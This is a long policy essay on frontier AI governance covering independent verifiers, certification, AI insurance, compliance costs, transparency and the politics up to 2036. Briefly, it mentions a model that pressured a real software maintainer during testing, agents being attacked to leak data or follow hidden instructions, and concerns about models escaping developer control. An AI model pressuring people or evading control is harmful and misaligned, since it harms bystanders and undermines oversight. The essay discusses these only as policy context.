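The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 final report on the 737 MAX cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the responding employees authorised to act for the FAA, 39 per cent perceived possible undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The American verification bills would avoid the most obvious mistake of the Boeing case by requiring verifiers to be independent of the developer. Making sure verifiers have the information they need is harder. A frontier developer can also make a model more capable after the main safety tests, or give an agent new permissions, and an outside verifier may not notice. Connecticut's HB 5222 would make verifiers reassess a model after a material change to its training data, intended use or setting. But the developer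 would still have to recognise the change as material and report it, and Boeing did not treat its changes to MCAS as material.

### Industrial silicone and announced visits

The European breast implant scandal also happened despite an independent certifier. In the EU, private certifiers called notified bodies approve many medical devices before sale. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the large German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system. PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women around the world.

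TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. During those years it never had the implants tested or examined the company's business records, which would have shown that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. PIP's founder later told police that staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons noticed that many implants ruptured.

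In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers of medical devices had no general legal duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to investigate only when something suggested that a device might not comply. A French appeal court nonetheless found the certifier TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The EU has since required these certifiers to make at least one surprise visit every five years.

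A verifier of frontier models could make the same mistake if it read a developer's safety procedures but never tested the model that customers use. It could compare the developer's bills for computing power, the equivalent of PIP's gel invoices, with the training runs the developer had declared. SB 813's final text doesn't mention surprise inspections, although the state could still include them in its criteria. FRONTIER's promise of access at any time is closer to what the PIP inspectors needed.

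### What happens when verifiers compete

Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce cheaper and better methods, but it can also produce laxer ones. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Drivers could choose their garage, and those whose cars failed were less likely to come back. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars.

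The drivers wanted to pass, and a cleaner car mainly benefited other people. Developers are in a similar position when a test concerns biological weapons. Competition among verifiers might work better when customers care about the harm. A hospital that buys an AI system wants it to protect patients' data, so a developer could gain business by choosing a verifier known to be strict.

Lawmakers have tried to counter the incentive to be lenient with several licence terms:

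- **Fees that do not depend on the result.** SB 813 lets verifiers charge market rates but forbids payment terms tied to their findings. The July FRONTIER text has the same rule for compliance auditors and also bans financial interests between auditor and developer.
- **Losing the licence when the method fails.** Connecticut could revoke a verifier's approval if a model it had verified caused the harm it was supposed to prevent, and the harm exposed a material flaw in its methods. California must develop procedures for suspending verifiers for poor standards, conflicts of interest or weak cybersecurity.
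- **Public scrutiny of the verifiers.** California's must report their methods and relevant changes in funding each year. FRONTIER would have Congress's auditors report annually on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

Fathom argues that the government's power to revoke licences lets verifiers improve their methods without lowering the public standard. The threat of revocation is credible if the government has other verifiers to turn to. If there are only two, and every large developer needs one, revoking a licence could halt the whole industry, so officials will hesitate to do it.

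These terms still let a developer leave a strict verifier for a lenient one. Even if the developer can't pay for a pass, a verifier may be lenient to win next year's contract. The pollution experiment in Gujarat suggests that assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a central fund would be a stronger remedy.

Verifiers may also depend on developers for computing resources as well as fees. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. Verifiers would need a large budget to work without such help, but accepting it would give them a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

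Who can sue the verifier is also disputed. The federal draft that preceded FRONTIER would have shielded verifiers from liability, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. A small non-profit might refuse to certify a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage unless it had such a shield. But the shield would also give verifiers less reason to be careful, and people in the position of PIP's patients would have nobody to sue if the developer went bankrupt.

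### Insurers that ran their own inspections

An insurer has a reason to inspect carefully that an ordinary certifier lacks, because it must pay the claim if a defect it missed causes an accident. Steam boilers often exploded in nineteenth-century American factories, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold insurance together with regular inspections. Finding a cracked plate could save the company a claim, so it spent a large part of its premiums on inspection.

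Electricity created a similar need. Insurers sent William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to examine the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The next year he opened a testing laboratory with money from fire insurers, and it became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL tested samples of wire, switches, fire doors and other products, and wrote standards for them. Manufacturers whose products passed could use its label, and UL's inspectors visited factories to check that later products matched the tested sample. Insurers and local building inspectors came to expect the label, so manufacturers had reason to seek it even where no law required it.

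Insurers could do this because fires and boiler explosions were common. They could count claims, see which wiring caused them and charge less for safer buildings. A single fire also rarely threatened the insurer itself. Nuclear accidents are much rarer, but insurers can use INPO's detailed inspections to set premiums.

### AIUC-1 and insurance for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, is trying to repeat UL's approach for AI agents. Its founders include former employees of Anthropic and METR. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society, which includes the use of agents for cyberattacks and weapons.

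Before an applicant receives an AIUC-1 certificate, an independent auditor examines its policies and safeguards. Testers then attack its AI agent, for instance by trying to make it reveal another customer's data, invent a refund policy or follow instructions hidden in a document. Schellman, which also certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, was the first firm to become an AIUC-1 auditor. A certificate lasts a year. The tests must be repeated at least every three months and AIUC updates the standard quarterly, which suits the speed of AI far better than ISO's three-year cycle.

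Early certificate holders included ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents to businesses, and UiPath, which sells them software and agents for automating office work. Certifying these products is a different task from judging whether the underlying frontier model could escape its developer's control.

In early 2026 ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents based on the certificate. AIUC has advertised cover of up to $50 million for losses from causes such as data leaks, copyright infringement and an agent's false statements. If an airline's voice agent promised customers refunds they were not entitled to, such a policy could reimburse the airline. AIUC both writes the standard and sells the insurance, which creates a conflict of interest because it could lower the standard to win customers. If it did, the insurers that back its policies would have to pay more claims, so the conflict is less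 serious than it would be for a certifier with no money at risk.

### Why insurers are excluding AI

Other insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded them. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Berkley's wording could exclude a claim arising from almost any use of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

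These exclusions could help specialists like AIUC, because a business that loses AI cover under its ordinary policy has to buy it elsewhere. Specialist insurers can then insist on tests. The exclusions also reflect insurers' biggest worry, that a single fault will hit many customers at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million because of its AI agent. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and will very rarely have more than twenty. A premium of $12,000 from each business brings in $12 million, which leaves something for tests and profit. If all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and there is a 1 per cent chance a year that a flaw makes them all fail, the average loss is still $10 million a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes $1 billion and has collected only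 $12 million. The Great Chicago Fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of insurers in much this way, because buildings they had insured separately burned in the same fire.

Insurance handles catastrophes even less well. Suppose a frontier developer has $20 billion in assets and a $2 billion liability policy, and its model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage.

| Who bears the loss | Loss if the catastrophe happens | Average loss per year |
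|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $2 billion | $2 million |
| Developer | $20 billion | $20 million |
| Everyone else | $978 billion | $978 million |

A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk would save society an average of $500 million a year, but it would save the developer and its insurer together only $11 million. The insurer would have no commercial reason to demand it, however well it understood the danger, and a premium based on the insurer's own expected loss would make the model look almost safe. Raising the developer's liability would not help, because a court cannot collect more than the developer and its insurer have.

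Nuclear power faced the same problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy a fixed amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any loss above that sum. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care how safely its rivals work. However, $16 billion would cover less than 2 per cent of the loss in the example.

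Insurance also depends on liability, so it can conflict with a safe harbour. If a certificate protects developers from lawsuits, they need less insurance, and insurers have less reason to inspect them. SAFE would have the opposite effect by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Developers would then want more cover against incidents like the Hugging Face hack, where the damage is significant but still within what an insurer can pay.

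## What transparency, audits and wide participation cost, and what they return

Audits, public reports and consultations require a developer to spend money, reveal secrets or take extra time. The expense is minor for the largest companies, but delays and disclosures that help a rival can do them far more harm.

### Thirteen companies, a hundred indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they tell the public. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover the data and computing power behind each company's main model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including those on Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies could then correct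 or add to the record, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Changes in method explain some of this movement. In 2024 companies could earn points by releasing information they had never published. For 2025 the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld them in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. Half as many companies agreed to write reports as in 2024, and one that declined said its team was too busy.

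Companies mostly publish what helps them sell. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so customers could not tell whether a high score came from skill or from having seen the questions. Companies earned 15 per cent of the points for describing the content of their training data and 26 per cent for disclosing computing power. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that competition discourages them from disclosing their computing power.

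IBM, which scored 95, earned every point for data and computing power. It shows that a company can disclose this information and stay in business, but IBM also had less to lose. It said its Granite model cost about $10 million, far less than a frontier model, so frontier rivals would learn little from its disclosures.

### Which secrets to publish

The main drawback of transparency is that rivals, attackers or opposing lawyers may use the disclosed information. This risk varies greatly from one disclosure to another. Writing the report is a smaller burden. Companies had four weeks to prepare theirs for the Index and could get up to two more on request.

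| Information | Who benefits from seeing it | Who could misuse it | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods and results | Customers, researchers | Developers that train on the questions | Public, except for held-out questions |
| Total training compute | Policymakers, researchers | Rivals, to a small extent | Public |
| Safety incidents | Regulators, other developers | Attackers, until someone fixes the flaw | Regulator first, public later |
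| Protection of model weights | Customers, auditors | Thieves | Outline for the public, details for auditors |
| New training techniques | Auditors, scientists | Rivals | Auditors and regulators |

Training compute is a good candidate for immediate publication. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already know the figure and could share it right away. They have to count their compute to find out whether Californian and European law applies to a model. A rival could use the figure to estimate the model's cost, but not to copy the model. In the 2025 Index, only IBM and the business software company Writer disclosed the compute for their final training run.

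Security justifies withholding less information than it may seem to. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model weights in enough detail to earn the point. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think disclosure at this level reduces security little, if at all. For example, a company can disclose that two employees must approve any copying of the weights without naming them.

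Incident reports need more care. California's SB 53 exempts them from public records laws to protect trade secrets and security, and the state publishes a yearly summary without names, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Officials can therefore learn about a new way to hijack agents before criminals do. But customers can't tell which company had the incident, so the company may lose no business over it.

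New training techniques are the hardest case, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic illustrated.

### What compliance costs

Few people have estimated what rules for frontier models would cost. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the strictest version of the AI Act's general-purpose rules then under negotiation. The think tank assumed that a developer would need five extra people, paid San Francisco salaries, for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, and for longer to evaluate a larger one.

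| Cost per model | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra internal evaluation | €0.36 million | €0.64 million |
| Outside evaluation | €0.10 million | €0.41 million |
| Documents and quality management | €0.36 million | €0.36 million |
| Total | €0.82 million | €1.41 million |
| Share of investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, made an allowance for outside evaluation that now looks low. Based on Thomas's estimate of an AI engineer's pay, four studies the size of METR's at Anthropic would cost a developer about $2 million, or about $10 million a year if the developer repeated them for five important releases annually.

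Most official cost estimates are for rules other than those on frontier AI. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, as The Future Society reports it, put technical documentation at €20,000 to €30,000 for one high-risk AI system and a quality management system at about €330,000. Commission staff left the quality management figure out of their estimate of the AI Act's cost, arguing that most companies already had such a system. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included it and got a much higher total, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Both methods are defensible, because the extra cost is small for a company that already has a quality system but not for a start-up that has to build one.

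California officially estimates that its recent rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions will cost the businesses they cover a total of about $3.4 billion in the first year. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* reports that cybersecurity audits account for $2 billion of that. AEI, a free-market think tank, published a version of the same analysis, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, which questions the official figures. California assumed 120 hours for a company's first year of risk assessments, while two language models asked to act as compliance officers estimated 400 to 580. A language model's guess is weak evidence, but a gap this wide is a reason to treat any single figure as rough.

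No comparable estimate exists for the reports that California requires on models that developers use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) leaves their cost to future research but suggests that developers could reduce it by publishing redacted versions of the confidential quarterly reports they already have to write for the state, instead of writing new ones.

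### Two worked examples

If evaluators, auditors and lawyers cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 per cent of it on them. A company with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent, which could put it out of business. The $20 million is an assumption, set well above the estimates for audits to avoid understating the cost of the rules.

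Size thresholds change this result. The table shows the cost as a share of revenue under the $500 million threshold in the California and New York laws and the $5 billion threshold in the July text of the federal FRONTIER Act. For simplicity, it assumes that companies below a threshold pay nothing.

| Annual revenue | No exemption | $500 million threshold | $5 billion threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
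| $100 million | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0 |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

A revenue threshold protects the smallest companies, but a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on $20 million in costs for $2 million in extra revenue. Lawmakers could reduce this jump in costs by phasing in the duties.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what an AI company can afford. The Future Society estimated that building a model with 10²⁶ operations requires investing about €2 billion. A start-up that has raised that much can easily pay for audits, even if it has hardly any customers yet, and its model may be as dangerous as Google's. The EU avoids this problem by basing its threshold on compute alone, at 10²⁵ operations. But training at that level costs only tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission,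 so a $20 million bill could be a serious burden for some of the companies the EU covers.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that a threshold based on compute could cover harmless systems and miss smaller models that pose real risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

The second example is a 30-day delay in releasing a model that would raise a developer's yearly revenue of $50 billion by a fifth, or $10 billion. The delay would defer about $0.8 billion in revenue ($10 billion × 30/365), roughly 40 times the fixed cost in the first example.

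How much of that sum the developer loses depends on whether the delay reduces the model's earnings or only postpones them. If a rival's model makes the new one obsolete on a fixed date, the developer loses the whole $0.8 billion. If the model earns its $10 billion a month later, and the developer's cost of capital is 10 per cent a year, the loss is about $80 million in interest. The smaller figure is more realistic when every rival has to wait too. The wait is shorter if outside testers work alongside the company's own, as they could under Hassabis's plan.

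This cost grows with the company's revenue. A developer with $100 million in revenue that expected the same 20 per cent gain would defer $1.6 million, the same share of revenue as the larger company. The exception is a start-up with no product on the market, which would have to pay its staff for another month with no income.

### Consultation and consensus

The main drawback of wide participation is delay. Europe's first AI standard took 41 months, partly because of disputes within the committee. Independent experts finished the EU code of practice eight months after its first draft, despite consulting more than 1,000 participants. The code was probably faster because the experts made the final decisions, whereas a standards committee needs its members to agree. Consulting many people therefore seems to take much less time than giving them a veto.

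The EU's grants to groups that represent small firms and the public in standards work total about €4.2 million a year on average, much less than one developer's compliance bill in the first example.

In return, rule-makers get information that developers lack. During one British test, a model put pressure on a real software maintainer, and people in that position could tell a committee how realistic testing affects bystanders. Participation can also make a rule more useful to industry. Knut Blind, an economist who studies standards, concludes in a paper for the British foundation Nesta that standards promote innovation under certain conditions, including an open process, though he adds that few empirical studies exist. Wiegmann, in *Setting the Stage for Innovation*, argues from three studies of standard-setting that innovations succeed only if they fit society's demands, and that standards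 can help balance conflicting interests.

Neither estimates the value of legitimacy, which would be hard to do. A developer might value it most after an accident, when voters decide whether to trust the existing rules or demand harsher ones. The evidence is strong enough to justify broad consultation with a firm deadline, but not to justify waiting years for unanimity while new models keep appearing.

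### Lessons from standards and privacy law

Research on other industries gives some idea of how rules affect innovation. *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017) used a survey of German firms to compare how formal standards and government regulation relate to innovation efficiency, roughly how much innovation a firm gets for what it puts in. In markets with little uncertainty, standards were associated with lower efficiency and regulation with higher. In very uncertain markets, the pattern was reversed.

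Frontier AI is a very uncertain market, so this result supports starting with standards and turning them into law once people know which tests work. But few of the German firms can have resembled a company that spends billions on a single model. The survey also measured innovation, not harm to the public, and a standard could help innovation because it requires very little of firms.

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is the best-studied recent example of technology regulation. It applies to nearly everyone who handles Europeans' personal data. In the year after it took effect in May 2018, European technology ventures attracted 26 per cent fewer investment deals a month relative to American ones, and ventures up to three years old about 30 per cent fewer, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021).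 This comparison overstates the loss if some investors moved their money from Europe to America, although a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) later found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU but partly made up for this by investing alongside European partners.

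There were also fewer new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. It attributes the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and finds that the number of new apps fell by half. The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40 per cent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, so the lost apps were probably not all junk. The 2022 study compares the app store before and after the law, so other changes in 2018 could account for part of the fall.

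The benefits are harder to measure. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviews dozens of studies and acknowledges that economists may have neglected what the GDPR was meant to achieve. Apps became less intrusive, and by the law's second year European firms had cut the data they stored on Microsoft's cloud service by 26 per cent relative to American firms. In one survey, Polish students valued four of the new rights at a combined €6.50 a month per student.

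The GDPR results are a poor guide to how regulation would affect the largest AI developers. Most of the harm fell on small and young firms, which frontier laws largely exempt. Uncertainty about what regulators would accept may also have deterred investors, but a dozen developers can reduce that uncertainty by asking a regulator directly. The results are a better guide to the effects of the EU's rules for high-risk AI, which apply to many ordinary businesses.

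### Liability and medical implants

Liability can discourage innovation by companies that nobody has sued. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sudden rise in the legal risk facing American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly. A big chemical company can stop selling to implant makers without losing much revenue, but the implant makers can't make their products without the materials.

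Frontier developers are in a similar position to those suppliers. If courts held them responsible for every medical mistake involving their models, they might refuse to serve medical start-ups and keep selling to everyone else, which would hurt the start-ups most. This is an argument for dividing liability carefully between the developer and the company that builds the product. It is a weaker argument against making developers liable for what their own agents do during testing, because no start-up depends on the outcome.

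Lawsuits can also steer innovation towards safety. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that litigation reduced the number of new medical devices in the affected category but did not slow firms' patenting, and appeared to lead firms to develop safer devices. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (2023) gives examples of inventions that reduce risk, such as syringes with needles that retract after use. The AI equivalent would be tools that stop an agent from leaving its test environment. However, an AI catastrophe might happen without the many earlier injuries and lawsuits that a device maker can learn from.

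### Whether safety rules protect the incumbents

Some evidence supports the accusation that big AI companies want rules in order to keep out competitors. Fixed costs are a greater burden on small companies, and large web vendors gained market share after the GDPR took effect. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy & Market Concentration*, examined the outside vendors that websites use for services such as advertising. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of vendors by 15 per cent. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, which made the market 17 per cent more concentrated, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained share. Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising.

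The fixed-cost argument is much weaker for frontier models. Competing at the frontier takes billions of dollars for chips and staff, so compliance adds very little to the cost of entry. Companies too small to train such models are mostly exempt.

The content of the rules could still protect incumbents. Suppose a standard required every developer to monitor how people use its models. A company that runs its model on its own computers could comply, but the developer of an open-weight model could not, because its users run the model themselves. Such a rule might be justified for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but for a harmless model it would only remove a cheap competitor. A revenue threshold wouldn't help a large open-weight developer such as Alibaba, so who writes the standard matters a great deal.

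Supporters of standards reply that credible assurance makes the market bigger. A hospital may refuse to buy any AI system until someone it trusts has checked it. A trustworthy certificate could help an unknown company more than it would help Google, which the hospital already knows. If a certificate cost a start-up $2 million and the start-up kept 20 cents of every extra dollar of sales, the certificate would pay for itself with $10 million in new sales.

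The Transparency Index offers some support for this reply. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored on average more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions. But the first group had only four companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39. The faster growth of factories certified under ISO 9001 is better evidence.

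Both sides can be right about different rules. Assurance enlarges the market when it covers a risk to customers, such as a data leak. A certificate for a risk to outsiders is mostly a cost to the company, so the rule has to be designed to avoid favoring incumbents, through size thresholds, independent authors and tests that open-weight developers can pass.

### Cheap rules and expensive ones

Several rules would cost little innovation for the safety they could buy:

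- **Confidential incident reports with public summaries.** A developer has to investigate a serious incident anyway. Telling the regulator takes little extra work and gives other companies a chance to avoid the same failure.
- **Protection for whistleblowers.** California requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to update the employee every month, Skadden notes. This costs almost nothing when there is nothing to report.
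- **Publication of training compute and test methods.** Outsiders could then judge claims about a model without learning how to build it.
- **One report for several regulators.** CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state laws and international rules share many core priorities. If regulators accepted a common format, developers would not have to write the same report several times.
- **Outside audits during development.** The largest developers can easily afford them, and an audit that runs alongside the company's own tests need not delay a release.

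Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law?* makes a similar case for starting with structured disclosure, but disclosure alone doesn't stop a dangerous model.

Measures that do stop or contain one cost more. Monitoring for OpenAI's Astra took a fifth as much computing power as the agents themselves. At that ratio, a developer that spent $1 billion running agents internally would spend another $200 million monitoring them, ten times the fixed cost in the first example.

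A 30-day review can be worth its cost even if it only slightly reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. It would save society $1 billion on average, more than the $0.8 billion in revenue that the developer defers. If it lowered the chance by only one in ten thousand, it would save $100 million on average, which would justify the delay if the developer lost only the interest on the deferred revenue, but not if it lost the sales for good. The developer's lost revenue also overstates the cost to society, since customers can keep using older models or buy from a rival in the meantime. Nobody yet knows which probability is closer to the truth, because testers don't know how many dangerous models a month of review would catch.

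## What will decide which private rules become binding by 2036

No American law yet requires a developer to get outside approval before releasing a model. Whether that changes by 2036 depends first on the federal government, because most frontier developers are American. It also depends on whether other governments can agree on common rules, and on how quickly developers not bound by those rules catch up.

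### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 they will be able to demand documents and make executives testify. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan bills on independent testing of advanced models, liability for harm, and the effect of data centres on electricity bills. Representative Lori Trahan will push the first two. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with the power to police developers. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, named electricity costs among his priorities, so frontier safety will compete for time with an issue that voters see on their monthly bills. Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed in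 late November, when one senator proposed a select committee on AI, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

Trump would have to sign any of these bills. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Earlier that month he had said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. He might therefore accept a light law.

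Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. The Democrats have far fewer. They could instead attach AI rules to a bill that must pass every year, such as the defence bill, which has already carried a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could also build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. He thought "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate", but gave no figure.

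Developers and Republicans may also accept federal duties in exchange for relief from state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, the draft that would override those laws, and was meant to set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This bargain becomes more attractive as more states follow California, New York and Illinois, so state laws could help produce a federal law even if it replaces them.

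Congress can also put pressure on companies without passing a law. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. By January the six signatories of the White House accord should have hired their auditors, and a committee could ask each chief executive what the auditor is allowed to see. The accord has no penalties, but an executive who lied to Congress about complying with it would be committing a crime.

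Democrats have other targets. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers have announced. On 23 November Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and of the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. While they are investigating the department, Democrats may hesitate to let the commerce secretary suspend work on dangerous models, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act proposed.

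Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his opposition covers only about two of the ten years to 2036. Congress's work before then may matter mostly as preparation for the next president, who will inherit draft bills, hearing records and perhaps two years of audit results.

### Twenty-one countries and a possible oversight body

Other governments have begun to act without waiting for the United States. In September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, about a plan for common AI rules. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Carney replied within ten minutes that Canada would take part. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits.

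The result was a joint statement, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by outsiders with enough access.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to trusted evaluation.
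- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first demand does not specify who would make the testing mandatory. Leaders or ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by 22 September, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Few of the signatory countries are home to a frontier developer, so most could influence developers only through access to their markets.

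The next day Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI wanted the United States to lead that work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump said the United States rejects global governance of AI. A company risks little by asking for international standards while its own government is blocking them, but Altman's speech will make it harder for OpenAI to oppose such standards later.

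On 9 November some of these governments went further when the leaders of nine countries, now including Britain, France and Japan, signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also promise to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, where most existing laws are weak.

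The Paris signatories also promise to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" leaves room for a government to adopt a private body's tests instead of writing its own. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties, and developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both this declaration and the White House accord. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris declaration, nor did any Chinese developer.

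### Britain's year at the G20

Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and all six of the powers missing from the September statement are members. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency and work towards common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, as EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports.

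In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) sees an opportunity for Britain to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but says it needs the United States and China on board. That condition is demanding because the G20 works by consensus, so one government can weaken or block a text. G20 agreements are also not legally binding, so each member would still have to pass its own law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, and no country would legislate if they all waited for the others.

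Countries other than the United States and China could still cooperate on testing. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help organise them, and Britain and Norway agreed in November to work together on AI security and international governance. Britain's well-funded AI Security Institute would be a natural base for a shared testing programme, which would need developers' cooperation but not Trump's approval.

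### Three months behind

Even a strict American law might soon miss comparable models. In early December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's calculation from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Suppose every American developer found on 1 January that its newest model could do something dangerous, and withheld it. If open-weight models stayed three months behind, anyone could download one with similar abilities by about 1 April. A 30-day review would end well before then and could give software companies time to fix the flaws the models had found. A 90-day wait would use up the whole lead. Even a permanent American ban on releasing the capability would delay public access by only three months. After that, the developer of the open-weight model could not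 switch off copies that other people were running.

The gap varies by subject, though. In October, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, so a rule about hacking would gain more time than a rule based on general ability. The three-month figure also covers only models the public can use. American developers have stronger models in-house, and rules on how they use those models for research would stay useful for longer.

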